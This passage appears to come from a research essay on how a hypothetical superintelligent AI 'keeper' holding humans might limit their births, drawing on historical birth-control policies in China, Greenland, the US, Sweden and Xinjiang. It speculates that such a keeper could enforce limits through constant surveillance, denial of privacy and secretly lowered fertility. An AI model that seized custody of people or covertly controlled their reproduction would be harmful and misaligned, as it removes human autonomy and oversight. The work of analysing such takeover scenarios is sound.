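Without a limit, the four couples would have 11 children. With eight licences, two per couple, the price settles between $30,000 and $35,000. At $32,000, couple D sells its spare licence to couple A, who would have paid up to $60,000 for a third child. Both couples are better off than if every couple had to stop at two. Couples B and C keep their two licences because they value a second child at more than the price and a third at less.

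But how much people will pay depends on how much money they have. If couple B lost half its income, it might be able to pay only $45,000 for a first child and $25,000 for a second. Couple A would then outbid it for the last licence and have a fourth child, while B would sell one of its own licences and have only one child, even though it wanted a second as much as before.

Boulding thought the scheme would reduce inequality, since rich people would spend their money on children and poor people would earn some by selling licences. In "Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements" (2009), the economist David de la Croix and the philosopher Axel Gosseries found that the effect depends on the price of a licence. Poor couples usually want more children. If licences are cheap, they keep having large families and buy licences from richer couples, which moves money to the rich, but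 if licences are expensive enough, poor couples have fewer children and become the sellers. De la Croix and Gosseries also found that limiting births raises the average education of the next generation, since parents with fewer children can spend more on each.

They extended the idea to populations that are too small. The government would require everyone to have a certain number of children, but people could buy exemptions from others willing to have more. A keeper might need both versions, first to stop growth and later to stop a decline.

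Of all the policies in this history, tradable birth licences fit a population cap best. The keeper could issue one licence for each death, and could remove the problem that wealth poses for Boulding's scheme by giving everyone the same income. The price of a licence would also show how much the cap was hurting people. If it fell to zero, nobody would be going without a child because of the cap, and the keeper could drop the scheme. The licences would still need enforcement, because trading them does not settle what happens to a couple who conceive without one.

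### Which obstacles a keeper would share

A keeper would have little trouble meeting five of Berelson's six criteria. A superintelligent AI could presumably develop a contraceptive that it could give to everyone and reverse for one couple at a time, which was beyond the technology of 1969. It could easily afford and administer the programme, it would not need a legislature's approval, and the limit would probably work. Whether the limit met the sixth criterion, ethical acceptability, would depend on the keeper's values.

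Voters ended India's sterilization drive within two years and embarrassed Singapore's government into changing course, but kept humans could not vote their keeper out. Even without elections, China's one-child policy met opposition from scholars, journalists, business leaders and members of the national legislature, whom Wang and colleagues credit with helping to end it. Arguments like theirs would persuade a keeper only if it cared what people wanted or had misjudged its own interests. Outside pressure is not a dependable safeguard either. In 1983, the year of China's greatest surge in forced operations, the United Nations gave its first population awards to the minister directing that campaign and to Indira Gandhi.

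The need for young people has been the main reason governments have reversed birth limits in recent decades. China, Singapore and Vietnam all changed direction when they began to worry about who would work, pay taxes and look after the old. An AI keeper that ran its own industry would gain nothing from human workers, and its machines could care for an ageing population for as long as that population lasted. It would therefore lack the main reason governments have had for ending their limits.

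Governments also depended on officials who lived among the people they policed. Chinese village cadres had neighbours and relatives who wanted sons, and many ignored births over the limit or took bribes. After 1991, cadres enforced the limits more strictly because their careers were at risk, but this also gave them a reason to leave births out of their reports. Parents could hide a child with relatives for years. A keeper could replace officials with AI systems, and if it assigned several guards to each person, it would know of a pregnancy almost at once. People could still evade the limits if the keeper gave them real privacy, but it might not do so for fear of what they could build on a hidden computer.

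Much of the violence in China and India resulted from crude methods. Officials often learned of an unauthorised pregnancy only when it was well advanced, and they relied on abortion and surgery to enforce the limits. In 2012, photographs of Feng Jianmei lying in hospital beside her stillborn daughter caused outrage across China. Officials had forced her to have an abortion at seven months. An AI keeper that prevented conception would not need to force abortions. Its limit would be gentler in practice but also much harder to resist, because couples would have no official to bribe and no pregnancy to hide.

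The lessons governments learned about people are more likely to carry over. China introduced its rural exemptions in 1984, after finding that it took enormous force to hold farmers to one child. Vietnam's two-child limit needed only modest fines. A keeper that disliked causing misery would have the same reason to set its limit near the number of children people want. If that number is below two, as it now is in most large economies, the keeper might have little to enforce. China's experience also suggests that people can get used to small families within a generation. But none of these programmes lasted much more than 50 years, so they cannot show how people would behave after ten generations under a limit they knew was permanent.

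If the keeper wanted the human species to continue, kept humans could resist birth limits by threatening to have no children at all, a threat that has rarely mattered to governments. It could influence the keeper only if the keeper wanted willing parents and had no stored embryos to use instead. Nearly everyone would also have to give up having children, which is what they were demanding to be allowed to do.

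States are a weak analogy for an AI keeper, mainly because states and their citizens needed one another. Even China's leaders wanted a prosperous country and had to deal with the only children, the surplus of boys and the bereaved parents their policy produced. Governments have had much less to fear from small groups that depended on them for medical care and had little political voice. Such groups, including the women and girls of Greenland whom Danish doctors fitted with IUDs, were in a position closer to that of kept humans.

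## When governments limited the births of people in their care

### Contraception in Greenland

Greenlanders in the 1960s depended on the Danish state for their hospitals, schools and housing. Greenland was a Danish colony until 1953, when it became part of the kingdom, and Denmark ran its health service until the end of 1991. As Danish spending raised living standards, people lived longer and had more children. According to Lekvall (2025), in *The Danish ‘Coil Campaign’ in Greenland*, the population doubled from about 25,000 in 1953 to 50,000 in 1980, and yearly births rose by almost 80% in 15 years, to a peak of 1,781 in 1966.

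A Danish family planning association brought the IUD to Greenland in 1964. In 1966 and 1967 a Danish doctor named Rosen tested it on women in three towns, using devices donated by the Population Council, and Denmark's health authority then cleared it for general use. In *Uvildig udredning af antikonceptionspraksis i Kalaallit Nunaat i perioden 1960-1991*, an inquiry commissioned by the Danish and Greenlandic governments, Jensen, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found that 684 women had an IUD at the start of 1968 and 1,766 had one a year later. By the end of 1970, doctors had fitted at least 4,070 women, about half of all Greenland-born women of childbearing age. Danish authorities put the figure at up to 4,500 by the mid-1970s, according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of Greenlandic women and girls were forcibly given contraception* (2025). Both totals include women who agreed to have an IUD,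 and nobody knows how many did not.

Greenland's total fertility rate fell by two thirds in 11 years, from 7.4 in 1964 to 2.4 in 1975. Denmark never set a limit on family size, yet the rate fell faster than China's did in the 1970s under quotas and threats. IUDs were only part of the cause. The birth rate had stopped rising by about 1965, before most women had an IUD, and by 1975 there was one abortion for every two live births.

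Contraception was officially voluntary, and the health service had leaflets about it in Greenlandic and Danish. In practice, doctors took the initiative. They reported in 1969 that women rarely asked for an IUD but often accepted one when a doctor offered it after a birth. Ministry officials were surprised that so many women had IUDs when so few had asked for them. Svend Haugaard, a Danish member of parliament, saw the women's lack of initiative as a problem to solve. Residents of Ittoqqortoormiit, on the east coast, told officials that the campaign was too forceful, but Jensen and colleagues found no sign that the officials acted on the complaint.

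The inquiry also heard from 354 women, who described 488 occasions on which they received an IUD or a contraceptive injection. Almost all had been between 12 and 37 at the time. *Denmark's apology to Greenlandic women* (Krebs and Andersen, 2025) reports that the researchers could document informed consent in only 47 cases. One woman, who was 14 when it happened, remembered someone coming into her classroom, telling the girls they needed an examination and taking them to the hospital. Others did not know they had an IUD, because a doctor had inserted it after a birth or during another procedure. Some later asked a doctor to remove it, and the doctor refused. Many suffered pain, bleeding or infections, and some could never have children. A few described physical force, or threats that the police would fetch them.

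Until October 1973, the law required a parent's consent before a doctor could give contraception to a girl under 18. The women described 54 occasions up to 1972 on which girls under 18 received contraception in Greenland, and they recalled consent, their own or a parent's, in only eight. Because these women chose to come forward, their experiences cannot show how common coercion was among the thousands who did not. The health workers who spoke to the inquiry either rejected the idea that anyone had given contraception without consent or were astonished by it. But the women's accounts come from every part of Greenland, and there are too many for one or two bad doctors to have been responsible.

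Governments mostly did not need open force, because the people in their care depended on them. Inger Platou told Reuters that she woke from what doctors had called a minor operation to find she had an IUD (Jacobsen and Barsoe, 2026). Complications left her infertile, and she later adopted two children. She said Greenlanders were "very deferential to authority because we are colonial children".

### What Danish officials wanted

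The campaign began as a way to prevent unwanted pregnancies, not to save money. A government commission recommended family planning for this purpose in 1964, though it considered population growth an advantage because Greenland could then supply its own workers. The commission assumed that unmarried women and mothers of large families often did not want their children. It took this idea from Denmark without asking whether it applied to Greenlandic families.

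Concern about Greenland's population grew in 1967, when officials calculated that it would rise from 35,000 in 1965 to 91,000 in 1990 if birth and death rates stayed constant. They thought this unrealistic and considered 75,700 more likely, but the minister for Greenland wanted a "shock report" for the public and for those who approved the budget. When a member of parliament asked how many people Greenland ought to have, an official could not name a number. He said the government's economic adviser had not worried about a doubling, but had assumed Denmark would send unlimited money. Without that money, very rapid growth could be a serious problem.

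Denmark had aimed to give Greenlanders full employment and roughly a Danish standard of living, which amounted to a welfare floor. At a meeting in January 1969, the head of its Finance Ministry asked whether rising births and rising transfers meant that Denmark should change those aims. The officials considered settling for the standard of western Jutland, one of the poorer parts of Denmark, encouraging emigration, and slowing population growth through family planning. A keeper whose ration is running out would have similar options. In April 1970 the minister told parliament that population growth had forced Denmark to spend more, and that the IUD was now helping to reduce births. A government plan the following year raised the possibility of stabilising the population through fewer births and more emigration.

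Public cost explains why politicians welcomed the campaign better than why doctors started it. Jensen and colleagues found that the 1967 forecast did not influence the decisions to test or approve the IUD. Doctors and officials had already decided that smaller families would be better for Greenlanders. They favoured the IUD over the pill partly because they doubted that Greenlandic women would take a pill every day. Krebs and Andersen give cost more weight and describe the campaign as a state plan partly intended to save money. The two motives would have been hard to separate at the time, since officials believed the policy was kind and it also reduced their budget problem. Once births had fallen, the ministry lost interest and abandoned a planned booklet on Greenland's "population explosion".

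Denmark had more than a hundred times as many people as Greenland, so the cost of a few thousand extra Greenlanders could hardly have threatened it. Danish officials still reacted to a trend and a forecast, decades before population growth could have become a heavy burden. This weakens the idea that a keeper would tolerate growth until people used a noticeable share of its resources. But the officials had to work within annual budgets and answer to taxpayers, which a keeper would not have to do.

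Greenlanders had little part in the decision. Their elected council was not involved, and a ministry official saw no reason to send it the usual 35 copies of Rosen's report on the trial. The council's chairman, Erling Høegh, received five. Someone, presumably Peter Heilmann, another member, pencilled on Heilmann's copy that "we" knew nothing about such things. Neither man opposed family planning, and Høegh had said that far too many Greenlandic children lived in misery. But in 1970 Høegh asked officials not to lower the population forecast too much, because Denmark might then cut its grants. If a keeper set the ration by the number of humans, their representatives would have the same reason to want more of them.

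### Apology, compensation and the question of genocide

Public recognition began in 2017, when Naja Lyberth, one of the women, started looking for others on social media. Newspaper and magazine articles followed, and in 2022 a podcast by Denmark's public broadcaster caused an outcry that led to the inquiry. In March 2024 a group of 143 women sued the Danish state. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen apologised on 27 August 2025, two weeks before the inquiry published its findings, and again at a ceremony in Greenland on 24 September. On 27 August 2026 Denmark passed a law to pay each affected woman 300,000 kroner, about $47,000. Baker (2026) reported in *Denmark passes compensation bill for thousands of Inuit in Greenland* that Qarsoq Høegh-Dam, one of Greenland's two members of the Danish parliament, asked how many people had died in the year between the apology and the compensation.

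The day after the law passed, Greenland's government published two reports on whether the campaign had violated human rights or amounted to genocide. The four experts it had appointed had disagreed and split into pairs. Both pairs found that giving contraception without valid consent had violated women's right to private and family life and had in some cases been degrading treatment. Under the UN Genocide Convention, measures intended to prevent births within an ethnic group are genocide only if they are meant to destroy the group in whole or in part. Jonas Christoffersen, a former head of the Danish Institute for Human Rights, and the psychologist Jensine Nedergaard found no evidence of such an intent and concluded that there had been no genocide.

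The lawyers Dalee Sambo Dorough and Miriam Cullen did not find that genocide had occurred either, but they left the question open. They thought the contraceptive campaign could not prove intent by itself, and that a court would have to consider it alongside other Danish policies, such as the removal of Inuit children to Danish families. But they saw a reasonable basis to believe that Denmark had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide, because it knew of a serious risk by 1969 and did not do all it could. Greenland's government accepted only their report, saying an expert had judged that the other did not meet scientific standards, according to Associated Press' *Reports split over whether forced contraception of Greenlandic women and girls constituted genocide* (2026).

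The legal dispute bears on how to describe a keeper that limits births to save resources. Lekvall asks whether controlling an indigenous population for financial reasons can count as intending to destroy part of it, and concludes that the Greenland campaign may have been genocide, though more investigation is needed. Dorough and Cullen find it hard to imagine how an attempt to greatly reduce one ethnic group could lack that intent. By their reasoning, a keeper that reduced humanity from billions to thousands would intend to destroy most of it, even without ill will. That reasoning would not cover a cap that held the population at its present size.

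In *Repairing and Re-pairing* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Veronika Fikfak argued that the dispute over genocide had distracted people from what Denmark owed the women and their community. On 7 October, eight independent UN human rights experts had also urged a return to that question.

### Sterilisation in American and Swedish institutions

The state had far more control over people in asylums and institutions for the disabled than over Greenlanders, who lived in their own homes. In the first half of the twentieth century, many governments sterilised people in these institutions. The best-known case is Carrie Buck's. Her foster parents had her committed to a Virginia institution in 1924, when she was 17 and pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her. Virginia had just passed a law allowing such institutions to sterilise inmates they considered likely to have defective children, and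 the institution chose Buck to test the law in court.

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". He also repeated Virginia's argument about cost. Virginia said it was supporting many people it could not safely release while they could still have children. If sterilised, they could leave, support themselves and be better off. Virginia proposed to take away one freedom and give back most of the others, much as an AI might offer the humans it keeps a free life under a population cap.

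The factual claims about Buck were as weak as the reasoning. Her daughter, the supposed third generation, later made her school's honour roll. The legal historian Paul Lombardo found that Buck's lawyer had sat on the institution's board and called no witnesses in her defence. Doctors also sterilised her sister Doris, who was told the operation was for appendicitis. Doris tried for years to have children and learned the truth about half a century later.

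About 30 American states passed similar laws, and their institutions sterilised more than 60,000 people, around a third of them in California. Some institutions released people only if they were sterilised, which freed beds when money was short in the 1930s. Officials chose whom to sterilise based on the belief that poverty and low intelligence were inherited. Most of the people they chose were poor, and several states singled out groups that included immigrants and black women. A government concerned only with cost would have had no reason to choose people this way.

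Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, more than 90% of them women. Many had asked for the operation, but a government inquiry later judged that more than 20,000 cases had involved force or pressure. The law allowed officials to act without consent if they judged a person unable to give it. In other cases they could make sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution, having an abortion or getting married. At the time, people in Sweden worried that there were too few births. The economist Gunnar Myrdal and his wife Alva, who did most to persuade the country to support families with children, also favoured sterilising people they thought unfit to be parents. A shrinking population would therefore not guarantee kept humans the freedom to have children, because an AI that wanted more births might still prevent some people from becoming parents.

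### Prisoners who want children

A prison that keeps couples apart prevents births even if it has no policy on them. Kirk Dickson was serving a life sentence for murder in England when he married Lorraine, whom he had met as a pen pal while she was also in prison. She would be 51 by the earliest date he could be released, so they asked for artificial insemination. The government refused in 2003, under a policy of granting such requests only in exceptional circumstances. It argued that losing the chance to have children was a normal consequence of imprisonment, that the public would lose confidence in a prison system that allowed prisoners to conceive this way, and that a child would suffer from having a father in prison.

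In *Dickson v. United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled 12 to 5 for a prisoner and his wife who had been refused access to artificial insemination. The court held that prisoners kept their right to respect for family life, and that the government could not take it away merely because the public might be offended. It found the policy's requirements so strict that officials never properly weighed a couple's interests against the public's. The court did not say that every prisoner must have access to insemination. By contrast, an American federal appeals court had ruled six to five in 2002 that a man serving a life sentence in California had no right to send his semen to his wife.

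The European judges noted that nobody had suggested insemination would endanger security or cost the state much. Britain had refused it for reasons of punishment and propriety, so a custodian might prevent births even when allowing them would burden it very little. A keeper that separated people to stop them from killing each other, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, would likewise end births as a side effect, and people would have to persuade it to make exceptions.

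### Births among the Uyghurs

In Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, the main motive appears to have been security. After a series of deadly attacks, the Chinese government detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, from 2017. By official figures, the region's birth rate fell from about 16 per thousand people that year to about 8 in 2019, while the national rate fell from about 12 to 10.5. The law still allowed Uyghur couples the same number of children, but the government raised the limits for the Han Chinese majority to match and began to enforce the limits strictly for everyone. In leaked records from one county, having too many children is a common reason for detention.

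In an August 2022 assessment, the UN human rights office reported that Xinjiang had 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people in 2018, compared with 32 in China as a whole, and that women had described forced IUD insertions. It found "credible indications" that coercive enforcement of birth limits had violated reproductive rights since 2017. It did not call this genocide, though the US government and an unofficial tribunal in London had both done so in 2021. The tribunal based its finding on the measures to prevent births.

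China rejected the findings, saying that it applied the same law to all ethnic groups and that births had fallen because of economic development, later marriage and the defeat of religious extremism. Development rarely halves a birth rate in two years, however. China also pointed out that the Uyghur population had grown. Its censuses counted 10 million Uyghurs in Xinjiang in 2010 and 11.6 million in 2020, but most of that decade came before the change in enforcement, and a young population can keep growing for years after its birth rate halves.

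The evidence on motive is less direct for Xinjiang than for Greenland, because the Chinese archives are closed. Officials linked large families to extremism, and some Chinese academics described the Uyghur majority in southern Xinjiang as a threat to stability. An AI keeper would have less reason to worry about a group's size. A government may fear protests, separatism or an unfavourable majority, which all depend on numbers, but a keeper would mainly fear a rival AI, which a few people could build.

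### How far these cases apply to a keeper

Doctors, officials and judges made most of these decisions, and the people affected had little or no say. The authorities nearly always claimed to be acting partly for those people's own good, and often believed it. They also tended to hide or not explain what they were doing, so they avoided the resistance China met when it openly imposed birth quotas on villagers. An AI keeper could go further and secretly lower everyone's fertility. Demographers already struggle to explain why birth rates are falling, so kept humans might not be able to tell whether their births were being limited.

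Most of the governments that acknowledged these wrongs took more than 50 years to do so. Virginia's governor apologised in 2002, 75 years after Buck's operation, and the state began paying survivors in 2015. Sweden agreed to pay compensation in 1999, 64 years after its first sterilisation law took effect, after a journalist wrote about the sterilisations. Denmark apologised 57 years after it approved the IUD for general use in Greenland. The Dicksons waited only a few years because they could appeal to a court outside Britain whose rulings the government had agreed to obey. No outside body has had that kind of power over China, and in October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the findings on Xinjiang.

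The women of Greenland could turn to a free press, courts and, after 1979, their own government. Denmark also had a rival in the United States, where President Donald Trump wanted Greenland and his administration drew attention to Denmark's mistreatment of Greenlanders. Krebs and Andersen doubted that this determined when Frederiksen apologised, but it made Greenlanders' goodwill more valuable. Kept humans would have no outside court or rival to turn to, unless the keeper had promised other parties that it would treat the humans well.

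These cases were chosen because the custodian limited births, so they cannot show how likely a custodian is to do so. About a third of American states never passed a sterilisation law. Neither did Britain, although it kept many people with learning disabilities in institutions that separated men from women, which had much the same effect. The UN agency for Palestinian refugees began work in 1950 with about 750,000 people and now has about 5.9 million registered, including descendants, an average growth of nearly 3% a year. It has offered family planning but has never limited births, even in years when it could not pay for its schools and clinics. But it does not govern the refugees, so it could not have enforced a limit.

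Governments that want to spend less on poor families can cut support instead of preventing births. From 2017, Britain stopped paying some benefits for third and later children. Births fell only slightly, so the main effect was to make large families poorer. A keeper that had guaranteed a welfare floor could not cut support in this way without breaking its guarantee.

American slaveholders had almost complete control over the people they held, and they wanted more births because they owned every child born to an enslaved woman. They encouraged pregnancies and sometimes forced them. After the United States banned the import of slaves in 1808, the enslaved population more than tripled, to nearly four million in 1860. Whether complete power over people leads to more births or fewer therefore depends on the custodian's interests.

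## Family life under a permanent limit

A limit on births directly affects only people who would otherwise have more children than it allows. Records of family size in countries without limits give a rough idea of how many people that is.

### How many people a limit would affect

In 2022, 18% of American women aged 40 to 44 had no children, 19% had one, 32% had two, 20% had three and 11% had four or more, according to *Number of Children Ever Born to Women Aged 40-44, 1980-2022* (Guzzo and Loo, 2023). Of these women, 63% had more children than a one-child limit would allow, and 31% had more than a two-child limit would allow.

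England and Wales are similar. The Office for National Statistics' *Fertility for those born in different years, England and Wales* (2026) reports that 15.7% of women born in 1979 had no children and 18.5% had one, which leaves 65.8% with at least two. An earlier bulletin from the same office, *Childbearing for women born in different years*, found that 38% of women born in 1978 had exactly two. If that share was the same for women born in 1979, about 28% of them had three or more.

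| | US women aged 40 to 44 in 2022 | Women born in 1979, England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Share a one-child limit would affect | 63% | 66% |
| Share a two-child limit would affect | 31% | 28% |
| Average number of children, no limit | 1.91 | 1.95 |
| Average with a two-child limit | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Average with a one-child limit | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The American average without a limit comes from *Is U.S. fertility at an all-time low?* (Hays, 2026). The averages with limits assume that women who had more children than the limit allows would have stopped at the limit, and that everyone else would have had as many children as they did.

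With a strict maximum of two children, each American generation would be about 31% smaller than the last. Even a three-child maximum would leave the average at 1.76, well below the replacement level of 2.1. If 18% of women have no children and 19% have one, the other 63% must average three to keep the population constant. A keeper with that goal would therefore have to let some couples have large families. A cap on the total population would have allowed these American women all the children they had, since their average was already below 2.1.

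The number of children people have may understate how many they want. In Gallup's July 2025 poll, *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children*, 40% of Americans thought two children ideal, 42% preferred three or more, and the average was 2.7. A one-child limit would therefore keep 82% of people below their ideal, and a two-child limit would do so for 42%. If everyone had their ideal number, each generation would be nearly 30% larger than the last. Gallup suggested that practical obstacles, such as the cost of housing and child care, keep people from having the families they prefer. If a keeper removed those obstacles, far more people could run into its limit.

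But the poll asked about the ideal family size in general, and people plan to have fewer children themselves. Pew Research Center's *U.S. adults in their 20s and 30s plan to have fewer children* found that Americans in those age groups planned to have 1.8 children on average in 2023, down from 2.3 in 2012. Gallup's average did not fall over those years, so it seems to be a poor guide to what people intend. The US National Center for Health Statistics' *Birth Expectations of Women Ages 20–49* (2026) reports whether women expected another child. Among women in their thirties, 54% of those with one child did, compared with 13% of those with two or more. A one-child limit would thus disappoint most of the mothers it stopped, while most mothers of two would have stopped anyway.

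### Families without siblings or cousins

A limit also changes the families of people who never wanted more children than it allows. Suppose every couple has k children and all of them grow up and do the same. Each person then has k − 1 siblings, 2(k − 1) aunts and uncles by blood, and 2k(k − 1) first cousins.

| Children per couple | Siblings | Aunts and uncles | First cousins |
|---|---|---|---|
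| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 24 |

The first only children have no brothers or sisters, but they still have aunts, uncles and cousins from their parents' larger families. When two only children have an only child, that child has no siblings, aunts, uncles or cousins. In an article that The Washington Times (2010) quoted, the demographer Nicholas Eberstadt described such children in China as having no blood relatives except "ancestors and descendants". Their grandparents' generation grew up in much larger families, because Chinese women had four or five children each in the 1950s and 1960s. A child whose parents both came from such families would have six to eight aunts and uncles, according to Conversable Economist's *Cousins and Kin Networks in China's Family Structure* (2023).

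A two-child limit has a milder effect. If American women kept having the same family sizes as in 2022, the average person would have about 1.7 siblings and 6.3 first cousins, counting every family of four or more children as four. With a two-child maximum, the average person would have 0.9 siblings and 2.5 first cousins. Births per woman would fall by about a quarter, but the number of cousins would fall by 60% because it depends on family size in two successive generations.

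Families are already shrinking without any cap on births. Max Planck Society's *Families will change dramatically* reports a projection that a 65-year-old woman will have an average of 25 living relatives in 2095, down from 41 in 1950. She would have fewer cousins, nieces and grandchildren, while young people would have more living grandparents and great-grandparents. This change would go much further if a keeper ended ageing. After five generations of one-child families in which nobody died, a newborn could have 62 living ancestors (two parents, four grandparents and so on up to 32 great-great-great-grandparents) and no relatives of their own generation.

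A keeper that wanted humans to survive would have to relax a one-child limit once the population reached the size it wanted, and women would then average about two children. Children would again have siblings and cousins, but people born during the decline could live their whole lives without them.

### Births in a population that lives for centuries

If a cap holds the population at P people who each live L years, it allows P / L births a year, and the share of people under 18 is 18 / L. The table gives the results for a cap of ten million.

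| Length of life | Births a year | Share under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 125,000 | 22.5% |
| 150 years | 67,000 | 12% |
| 300 years | 33,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 years | 10,000 | 1.8% |
| No death | 0 | 0% once the last children grow up |

Even with longer lives, women would average about two children, since each generation would have to replace itself. But parents with two children born three years apart have a child under 18 for 21 years, which is about a quarter of an 80-year life and only 2% of a 1,000-year one, so few people would be raising children at any given time. A town of 10,000 people who lived to 1,000 would have about 10 births a year and 180 children, compared with 125 births and 2,250 children if they lived to 80.

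An end to ageing would be hardest on people who were young when it began. Suppose a keeper ends ageing in a population of ten million already at its cap, and accidents then kill one person in a thousand each year. The 10,000 deaths a year allow 10,000 births. About 2.25 million people are under 18 at the start, enough for 1.1 million couples. Giving each of those couples one child would take 112 years, even if nobody older had any more children. The keeper would also have to preserve the couples' fertility until their turn came.

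If nobody died, a fixed cap would mean no more births, and childhood would disappear within 18 years. A keeper could avoid this by letting the population double once, which would be enough for every couple to have one child. It could also let people choose between a longer life and more births. If they agreed to die at 500, for example, the cap would allow 20,000 births a year. But each would-be parent would then have an interest in someone else's death, and the old might feel pressure to make room. Without deaths or growth, the people alive at the start would be the last generation, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we value depends on others living after us.

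### What China's limits did to families

China is the best source of evidence on how limits affect families, though its one-child policy lasted only 35 years and many rural couples were allowed two children. About 105 boys are normally born for every 100 girls. China's ratio rose from about 108 in the early 1980s to about 120 in the mid-2000s, as parents who wanted a son used ultrasound to learn the sex of a fetus and aborted girls. At 120 boys per 100 girls, one man in six has no woman his own age to marry.

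In a 2009 *BMJ* article, Wei Xing Zhu, Li Lu and Therese Hesketh used a large national survey from 2005 to find where China's sex imbalance was greatest. The ratio was close to normal among first births but reached 146 boys per 100 girls among second births in the countryside. It was highest in areas that allowed a second child only if the first was a girl, which gave couples with a daughter one more chance to have a son.

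The philosopher Sarah Conly blames sexism for skewed sex ratios, since India has one without limiting births and many rich countries have small families but normal ratios. South Korea's ratio also reached about 116 boys per 100 girls around 1990 with no quota, then returned to normal as attitudes to daughters changed. But the pattern of second births in China suggests that the limit made an existing preference for sons more harmful. A keeper that controlled conception could prevent people from choosing their child's sex, so its limit might not have this effect.

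Some girls who seemed to be missing were alive but unregistered. Yaojiang Shi and John Kennedy (2016) found about four million more 20-year-olds in China's 2010 census than births recorded for 1990 in that year's census. These additional people included roughly a million more women than men. The 2010 census also found 13 million people of all ages without household registration, most of them born outside the limits. Without registration, people could not legally attend a state school, marry or buy some train tickets. Li Xue, a second child born in Beijing in 1993 to parents who could not pay the fine, never went to school with other children and received her papers only in her twenties. China ordered officials to register everyone around the time it ended the one-child policy.

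Limits on family size also make parents more likely to lose every child they have. If each child has a 3% chance of dying before its parents, and the deaths are independent, a couple with two children has only about a one in 1,100 chance of outliving both. Chinese estimates in 2012 were that at least a million couples had lost their only child, and that about 76,000 more did so each year. Many were too old to have another. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake killed many only children at school, the authorities let bereaved parents have another child, and some women had operations to reverse their sterilisations.

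If medicine ended ageing but not accidents, this kind of loss would become common. A mother and her grown child would have the same risk of dying each year, so each would be equally likely to die first. Half of all mothers with one child would outlive that child, usually after centuries, and a third of mothers with two would outlive both. A keeper could give bereaved parents priority for new births, though a new child would not replace the one they had lost.

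#### How only children turn out

When China began limiting births, many people feared that the country would raise a generation of children who were spoiled and bad at compromise. Macmillan's *The Family*, a psychology textbook chapter, explains that people expected this because only children get more of their parents' attention and money and have no siblings to share with.

In "Little Emperors", published in *Science* in 2013, the economist Lisa Cameron and colleagues compared adults born just before and just after China's one-child policy began. They recruited 421 people in Beijing who were born in 1975, 1978, 1980 or 1983. Among those born in 1975, 27% were only children, compared with 91% of those born in 1983. Participants played games for real money. In a trust game, one player decided how much to send to another, the experimenters increased the amount, and the second player decided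 how much to return. Other games measured generosity and willingness to take risks and compete.

Cameron and colleagues compared people by year of birth rather than by whether they had siblings, because parents who chose to have one child before China's one-child policy may have differed from other parents in ways that also affected their children. They concluded that people who were only children because of the policy were less trusting, less trustworthy, less competitive and more averse to risk. On personality questionnaires, these people also appeared more pessimistic and less conscientious. There was no clear difference in generosity.

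Other research has been more reassuring. In a 1993 study of 4,000 schoolchildren in four Chinese provinces, Toni Falbo and Dudley Poston found few personality differences between only children and others, and some advantage for only children in schoolwork. In 2015, Falbo and Sophia Hooper combined 22 Chinese studies of mental health and found that only children had slightly fewer symptoms of problems such as anxiety and depression than people with siblings.

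These results do not directly contradict Cameron's, since a person can be free of anxiety and still distrust strangers. Only children in China were more likely to live in cities and have better-off parents, which may explain their good results in Falbo's comparisons. Cameron's method avoids that problem, but people born in 1983 also grew up in a more commercial society than people born in 1975, and it is hard to separate that change from the loss of siblings in a sample of 421 people from one city. The evidence gives little reason to think that growing up without siblings does serious harm, but none of it covers people whose parents were also only children, as most people's would be after a few decades of a strict limit.

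### Whether people have a right to more than one child

At a UN human rights conference in Tehran in 1968, governments declared for the first time that parents have a basic human right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and how far apart. Governments could still disagree about what "responsibly" required. A UN population conference in Bucharest in 1974 extended the right to all couples and individuals, but added that they should consider their duties to the community when using it. China ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, which has similar wording, in November 1980, within weeks of announcing its one-child policy.

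The legal scholar John Robertson gave the best-known philosophical defence of this freedom in *Children of Choice* (1994). He argued that having or not having children is so central to people's identity and the meaning of their lives that procreative liberty should prevail unless its use would cause substantial harm to others, and that anyone who wants to restrict it must prove the harm. This liberty protects people from interference but doesn't entitle them to help. A keeper could let people have as many children as they liked, refuse to feed them, and still respect the right. For people who depend on a keeper for everything, the right therefore needs a welfare floor to be worth much.

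In *One child*, Conly (2016) argued that nobody has a right to have more than one child. She considered two grounds for such a right. People may have a right to what they need for a decent life, but a parent with one child already has a family, and a right to food does not include lobster and champagne. People may also have a right to live by their own values, but only if they do not cause terrible harm, and Conly believed that a population of 11.2 billion, which the UN then projected for 2100, would cause such harm. The UN now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion, which weakens her case for a limit today but does not affect its logic.

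Conly ruled out forced abortion and sterilisation as ways of enforcing a limit. She compared them to shooting a trespasser who is crossing a far corner of your field, which you may not do even though he has no right to be there. She proposed education, free contraception, tax incentives and fines instead. She admitted that some parents and children would be worse off without larger families, but thought they would lose less than everyone would in an overcrowded world.

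The philosopher Sebo (2017), in *Review of "One Child"*, admired Conly's argument but found a gap in it. One extra child makes almost no difference to the climate, so Conly needs a principle that lets the state restrict people for harm they cause only together. In her example, ten people each give a grandmother a ninth of a lethal dose of poison, and all are guilty of murder even though any nine doses would have killed her. Sebo thought this case was too different from a global problem that unfolds over generations to settle the matter. He also asked what Conly would do if fines and education were not enough, and how her policy would affect poor people.

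In *Beyond the one-child policy*, the economist Roche (2017) objected that Conly never made clear whether her limit applied to a person, a couple or a family. People separate and have children with new partners. Britain also allows a fertility treatment that uses DNA from three people, and Roche asked whether someone who contributed 1% of a child's DNA would still be allowed another 49%. A limit of one child per woman would be easier to apply, but he considered it plainly sexist. He thought society should decide democratically on a plan for the whole population, perhaps with licences like those Singapore sells to car owners. His question would matter more for people who lived for centuries, because they might have dozens of partners, and a limit per couple would then hardly restrict them.

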